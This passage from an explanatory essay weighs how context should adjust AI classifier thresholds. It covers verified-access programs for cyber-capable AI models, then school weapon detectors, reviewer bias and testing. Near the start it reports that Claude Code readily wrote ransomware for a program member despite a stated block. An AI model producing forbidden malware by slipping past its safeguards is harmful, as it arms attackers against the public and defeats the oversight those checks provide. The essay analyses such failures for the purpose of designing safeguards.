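Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent, and an intruder can take over a verified account. Anthropic addresses both problems mainly through controls that apply after approval. Organizations with Red Team Access must run background checks and use login methods that resist phishing, and the login requirement will extend to Defense Access on 15 December. Anthropic keeps members' data by default to look for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time. Members who want to use Claude for their own customers need separate approval. The program doesn't yet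 cover products that let customers instruct the model directly, which would extend the relaxed rules to unverified people.

The credential may also deter misuse because it is tied to a real name and a stored record. An insider who abuses verified access risks losing their career and possibly being prosecuted, while someone who lies about their profession in a chat loses nothing if the lie fails.

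Mistakes can occur both when users apply for access and when they later use it. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days with better evidence, which helps honest users but also gives dishonest ones another chance. Approved users can still have permitted work blocked. In an email to one such customer on 2 September, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting false positives and said its team would review the specific block.

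The same email said that Anthropic would continue to block ransomware development, regardless of a customer's status in the program. But *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* had already reported that, after its author joined the program, Claude Code readily wrote ransomware. This single account predates the October revision and doesn't establish whether Claude Code would have refused before the author was approved. If the account is accurate, though, the program did not reliably block forbidden work by approved users, and one who intended misuse would have faced little more than the monitoring.

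OpenAI runs a similar program. It acknowledges in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that while it adjusts its classifiers, they may affect legitimate developers and security professionals. It also offers more permissive models by invitation. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of the more permissive models, refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyze compiled software without its source code, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. OpenAI first offered it to a limited group of vetted companies, organizations and researchers. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* adds that some abilities may come with extra restrictions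 where OpenAI can't see how customers use the model. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI thus changes the model as well as the checks around it, and because the model is more permissive, catching misuse depends more on monitoring.

### Better models need better classifiers

Verified access also affects which models the public can use. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with new safeguards, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in a test to write an exploit for a known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that the public model's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, research biology and distillation, which means training one model on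 another's answers.

By the end of November, Anthropic had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for its next models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

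Under the cost-minimizing rule, a classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more dangerous one. If a new model can help an attacker do ten times as much damage, the same classifier should act on evidence a tenth as strong, so it will refuse more harmless requests. Verification can spare professionals many of those refusals, but most of the public will have no credential. A general release therefore depends on a classifier that can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without knowing who is asking.

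## Limits that keep context from hiding a threat

Operators can use context but limit how far it lowers suspicion, for how long, or at what stage of the decision. Each limit brings back some of the false alarms that context removed but makes context harder for attackers to exploit. The example of the two corridors shows roughly how many false alarms each limit brings back.

### A minimum detection rate in every context

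A detection floor is a minimum detection rate that must hold in every context. To enforce it, the operator stages weapons in each place and caps the threshold at the highest value that still detects the required share of them. With a floor of 90 percent, the threshold in the band corridor can't exceed about 1.72. At that threshold, the false alarm rate is 4.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent at the hallway's threshold and 0.12 percent under the unrestricted context rule. A floor of 80 percent would allow a threshold of 2.16, with a false alarm rate of 1.5 percent.

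A floor on sensitivity causes many false alarms when the detector is poor at telling weapons from other things. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes such a case in its action against Evolv, which makes walk-through weapon scanners. In October 2022, an Evolv scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means half of all harmless students set off the scanner, a school that insisted on catching knives would have to search half its students by hand.

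A floor also covers only the routes and weapons that the operator tested. Blad reports that a student in Dallas wounded four people in 2025 after a classmate let him in through a locked side door. The scanners at the main entrance would not have stopped him, however high a floor they met.

### A cap on how far context can move the odds

A cap limits the context prior itself. Guns are 100 times rarer in the band corridor than in the hallway, so the context rule requires a likelihood ratio 100 times as high there. With a cap of 10, the rule requires a ratio only 10 times as high, however safe the corridor appears:

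threshold = 1.5 + ⅓ × ln 10 ≈ 2.27

The table shows the effect of different caps on the band corridor. The cost again counts a missed gun as 10,000 false alarms.

| Largest change in the odds | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost with one gun | Break-even point (guns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform rule) | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 67,500 | – |
| 3 times | 1.87 | 87% | 3.1% | 32,300 | 58 |
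| 10 times | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 14,000 | 33 |
| 30 times | 2.63 | 64% | 0.42% | 7,800 | 22 |
| 100 times (no cap) | 3.04 | 49% | 0.12% | 6,300 | 15 |

Limiting context to a tenfold change in the odds keeps 87 percent of the reduction in false alarms and more than doubles the break-even point. Few harmless objects score above 2.27, so allowing a further tenfold change would remove only about 10,500 more false alarms and cause the detector to miss another 28 percent of guns. The cap also reduces what an attacker gains by moving to the band corridor, from 45 percentage points to about 17.

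Capping the change at 10 has the same effect as assuming that at least 10 guns per million objects pass the band room, even if the estimate from the records is only one. The cap therefore works best when the school's estimate is wrong by about that much. If 10 of the hallway attackers can move, the cost for both corridors is about 164,000, almost the same as under the best rule for that number. If 30 can move, the cost is 197,000, which is slightly more than the 187,000 under the best uniform rule but much less than the 274,000 under the context rule without a cap.

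A cap on how much context can change the odds has to apply to the combined change, because separately capped changes can multiply. If a school let the place, the hour and a dress-up day each change the odds by a factor of 10, an attacker who combined all three could change them by a factor of 1,000. The cap also can't limit learned context, which is already part of the score.

A cap also doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. Suppose poor light in a stairwell lowers a gun's average score from 3 to 2. If the stairwell had the hallway's base rate, the best threshold would catch 84 percent of guns there. If the school considers the stairwell much safer than the hallway and applies the cap of 10, the detector catches only 44 percent. An operator who uses a cap therefore also needs a floor on the detection rate.

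### Context that can only raise suspicion

An operator can also let context lower the threshold but never raise it above the ordinary setting. The best single threshold for the two corridors was about 1.73. Under this one-way rule, the hallway's threshold drops to 1.5 because guns are more common there, and the band corridor stays at 1.73, where the detector catches 90 percent of guns. The total cost falls from 187,000 to about 176,000. That reduction of about 11,000 is a little under a quarter of what unrestricted context would save.

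One-way context suits information that people have little reason to invent, such as a chatbot user's statement that they are 14. But it does little to prevent the false alarms that make context attractive. Under a one-way rule, the classifier at Lawton Chiles could have counted the camouflage against the student with the clarinet, but not the dress-up day in his favor.

This design can become stricter over time, because every incident gives a reason to lower a threshold and nothing raises it again. Someone who phones in a false threat could also make the detector more sensitive throughout a building, causing more false alarms for everyone inside.

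### Random checks in lenient places

Random checks keep attackers from counting on leniency even if they know where the rule is lenient. The simplest version applies the strict threshold to a random share of the objects in the band corridor. To catch 77 percent of guns this way, the detector would have to use the strict threshold of 1.5 for 63 percent of objects and the lenient threshold of 3.04 for the rest, and its false alarm rate would be 4.3 percent. A fixed threshold of 2.27 catches the same share of guns with a false alarm rate of 1.2 percent. The random version does worse because it sometimes flags an object that scores 1.6 and at other times lets through one that scores 3.

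Random checks are more useful when they add evidence the camera doesn't provide. For example, a handheld metal detector can find a gun inside an instrument case. But the checks have little effect on detection unless they are frequent. If staff searched one person in ten outside the band room and always found a gun when there was one, the detection rate would rise from 49 to 54 percent. The threat of a search may also deter some attackers, though the corridor example can't show how many.

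The selection has to be random. If guards choose whom to stop, they replace the context rule with their own ideas about who looks dangerous, and nobody can measure or cap the effect of those ideas.

### Verified context that expires

Context data can be false or out of date. A school can reduce both risks by taking each fact from a source students can't edit, having a named employee confirm it, and giving it an end time. An allowance for costumes might end at 3:30 p.m. on the dress-up day, after which the detector returns to its ordinary threshold. If staff forget to renew an allowance they still need, the detector raises more false alarms, which people notice. Without an end time, a forgotten allowance would stay in place and cause more missed threats, which usually go unnoticed.

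Keeping the data current takes staff time, and busy staff may start approving entries without checking them. Verification also stops only forgery, so an attacker could still come in camouflage on a real dress-up day.

### Human review after an alarm

The last option is to keep explicit context out of the classifier and give it to the person who reviews its alarms. The classifier then uses the same threshold everywhere, and a reviewer who knows the timetable can quickly cancel an alarm set off by a clarinet.

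At a threshold of 1.5, the band corridor produces about 66,800 false alarms. If a reviewer recognizes 99 percent of the harmless objects and 95 percent of the guns, only about 670 false alarms would reach the police, and the combined detection rate would be 89 percent. The context rule produces about 1,200 false alarms and catches 49 percent of the guns. The review would take 186 hours at ten seconds per alarm. If the reviewer instead cancels every alarm from that corridor during band practice, the school still spends those hours but misses even more guns than it would with the context rule.

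Schools often lack the staff for careful review. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) covers all 24 of the state's school districts. It states that no detection system in use or under consideration there is fully accurate, so a person has to verify every alert. Operator training lasted between one hour and one day. Districts that can't afford dedicated staff for walk-through detectors rely on teachers, administrators and existing guards. According to the study, this may lead to fatigue, reduced vigilance and inconsistent screening.

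Reviewers also have to find something very rare. In the example, only about one alarm in 72,000 from the band corridor is a gun. Rarity makes both professionals and novices reluctant to report a target, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues calculated an average from 62 comparisons, which may be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Most of the experiments also had a target in 2 to 5 percent of images, so they reveal little about targets as rare as guns in a school. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners, though rarity is probably not the only cause.

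Hurrying makes the effect of context worse. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. With five seconds, the miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and the false alarm rate was 4.0 points higher. Some of the extra misses may reflect people running out of time, because the experiment counted no answer as "no weapon".

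In 70 percent of the pictures that contained a weapon, the weapon was in the same quarter of the image. Participants who had ten seconds to search found weapons there and elsewhere equally often. Those who had five seconds missed weapons in unexpected places 4.8 percentage points more often than weapons in the usual place. This suggests that a school could prevent some of the misses that context causes by spending a few more seconds on each alert, a short delay compared with the time police need to arrive.

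Half the pictures came with advice from software that was right 85 percent of the time. The advice lowered overall accuracy from 88.3 to 86.3 percent. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied on the software more when hurried. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that they did when comparing faces, so the effect may vary with the task.

### When reviewers should see the context

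Irrelevant information can also sway reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a criminal's face with three possible matches, each randomly assigned a software score or a piece of background information. People rated the face with the highest score as more similar to the criminal's than the one with the lowest (4.2 against 3.2 out of 7), but they were no more likely to choose it. Background information did affect their choices, and they most often picked the person whose description mentioned similar crimes.

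Forensic laboratories have a remedy called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners judge the evidence before they learn the context. *Biased and Biasing* recommends this order even when the context is relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. At a school, the reviewer would record whether the picture appears to show a gun before seeing the timetable.

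Showing the evidence before the context may not help when the evidence is weak. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes an experiment in which people judged how someone with a single gunshot wound had died. They relied more on the circumstances than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and those who saw the autopsy first changed their conclusions to fit the circumstances. An autopsy reveals relatively little in such cases, as does a blurred picture. But recording the first judgment would at least show when the context had changed it, and the school could send every alert that changed from "gun" to "harmless" to a second reviewer.

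*Science, evidence, law, and justice* discusses the objection that context makes examiners more accurate. It cites a model by Bill Thompson in which irrelevant information lowers examiners' thresholds and markedly raises the risk of convicting innocent people. A reviewer needs relevant information, such as a band timetable that helps explain what the object is, but doesn't need photographs from the last school shooting.

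### Keeping reviewers alert

Airports in many countries insert fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with 102 students searching for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped the students find the other targets. The benefit was about the same whether the added trials all contained a target and were spread out, or half contained a target and were grouped in one block. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a second experiment, with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the added targets matched the one people needed to find.

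If a school's planted pictures showed only rifles at the front door, they might therefore do little to improve detection of pistols in classrooms. Planted pictures also may not be the best use of staff time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

### Making sure a cancellation arrives

Canceling an alarm helps only if everyone who might call the police learns of it. At Kenwood not everyone did, partly because the system sends each alert to the principal and other school staff as well as the district's reviewers. According to The Banner, the district responded by reminding principals to contact a senior district official if they are worried about an alert, and the police are to remind school officers of their after-hours procedures.

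Reminders depend on people remembering the procedure in an emergency. The district could withhold alerts from school staff until a reviewer has confirmed them, but that would delay the warning about a real gun by up to two minutes in a case like Kenwood. Alternatively, the cancellation could replace the alert on every phone, and the police dispatcher could check whether an alert was still active before sending officers.

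What a dispatcher tells officers can matter a great deal. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020) describes an experiment by the criminologist Paul Taylor with more than 300 active officers. The officers carried laser guns and all heard a call about a possible trespasser. They then faced a life-size video in which the man quickly pulled a phone from his pocket.

| What officers heard after the first call | Officers who shot the man |
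|---|---|
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |
| Nothing further | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |

The officers who drove to Kenwood had heard about a suspicious person with a weapon. A school that passes on an unconfirmed alert as fact can make a false alarm much more dangerous. Accurate context reduced that danger in the experiment, so the police should also hear what the reviewers saw. But a report that mistakes a gun for a phone might make officers slower to recognize the gun, so the dispatcher should say how certain the information is.

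### Testing each context separately

Floors and caps are only as reliable as the detection rates they are based on, and real attacks are far too rare to measure those rates. The operator has to stage trials in which trained staff carry an inert replica past the cameras, after warning the police and everyone who receives alerts. The trials should include situations where the classifier rates a weapon as unlikely, such as when someone in ordinary clothes carries the replica in a classroom.

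If a detector catches 95 percent of guns, its chance of catching n in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To claim a rate of at least 95 percent with 95 percent confidence, the operator needs enough successful trials that a worse detector would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

That means 59 trials without a miss for one context and 590 for ten. At five minutes each, 590 trials would take about 49 hours.

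This test also rejects many good detectors. One that catches 99 percent of guns has only a 55 percent chance of passing 59 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 93 trials but gives the same detector a 76 percent chance of passing. The school has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the results look good would make a weak detector more likely to pass.

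Pooling the results would hide a context in which the detector does badly, which the trials should reveal. If a detector catches 99 percent of guns in nine contexts and 49 percent in the tenth, the average is still 94 percent. The trials also have to vary in weapon, lighting, angle and clothing, because 59 walks with the same replica on one afternoon provide much less information than 59 different situations.

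Testing in an empty building is safer but removes the crowds and instrument cases that make detection difficult. The operator could also paste images of weapons into ordinary footage, although the edges of the pasted objects can affect the results. After any change to the model or the context rule, the operator has to repeat at least some of the trials.

A list of detection rates by place would help attackers, so a school shouldn't publish it, but it can give the results to its board, an outside auditor or a regulator. The public reports from Maryland's study leave out details of individual schools for a similar reason.

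### Who gets the false alarms

A place or schedule can stand in for race, income or disability even when the classifier has no information about those traits. If families have to pay for instruments, a lenient threshold in the band corridor mostly benefits students whose parents can afford one. A strict threshold at the only entrance with a ramp affects disabled students most. Thresholds that differ between schools may correlate with the racial makeup of their neighborhoods.

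In the example, the unrestricted context rule makes a harmless object 56 times as likely to set off an alarm in the hallway as in the band corridor. Leniency for the musicians also raises the false alarm rate in the hallway, from 4.2 percent of harmless objects under the best single threshold to 6.7 percent under separate thresholds. The musicians get fewer false alarms but worse protection, since the detector misses half of the guns in their corridor.

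The limits that make the rule harder to exploit also make its false alarm rates more equal across locations. A harmless object is about 6 times as likely to cause a false alarm in the hallway as in the band corridor with a cap of 10, and 1.6 times as likely with a floor of 90 percent.

Equal detection doesn't guarantee equal false alarms. The detector trained to recognize the local clarinets caught 93 percent of guns in both corridors, but its false alarm rate was still about 11 times as high in the hallway. Raising the hallway's threshold would reduce this difference but make the hallway less safe. A better solution is to train the detector on the hallway's harmless objects too.

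The records behind a context prior may also be unfair. A school that searches some students more often will find more weapons among them, even if all students are equally likely to carry one, and the records then appear to justify more searches. Random checks at the same rate everywhere would give the school figures it could compare, but guns are so rare that the figures would be imprecise. The school should also compare false alarm rates between groups, because a rule that never mentions race or disability can still affect one group more than another.

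### What regulators and courts have done

The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely told customers its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. The scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. On 26 November 2024, the FTC filed a proposed settlement order, which Evolv had signed, that prohibits the company from misrepresenting its products' detection ability, false alarm rates or test results. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing. It offered 65 districts the chance to end their contracts early, and Blad reports that five did.

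The order applies to one company and sets no minimum detection rate. It could still matter for context rules, because an average detection rate may mislead a school if the detector performs much worse in some places. A vendor that reported results for each context would be less vulnerable to a complaint that its figures were misleading.

Maryland has begun to collect the evidence needed for a performance standard. Its 2025 report found no definitive research showing that detection systems reduce incidents, although seven districts said theirs had made schools safer. The Maryland Center for School Safety left evaluations of effectiveness and bias to the second year of the study, and the final report is due on 1 December 2026. Some lawmakers elsewhere want to move faster. By March 2026, Georgia's House had passed a bill that would require weapon detection at every public school, and legislators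 in South Carolina and Rhode Island had proposed similar bills.

Courts may settle some of these questions before legislators do. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, presents the Kenwood students' suit as a test of whether vendors are liable for false alarms. Omnilert also faces the suit over the gun its software didn't detect at Antioch. If companies have to pay for both false alarms and missed guns, damages could change the costs that they and their customers consider when setting a threshold.
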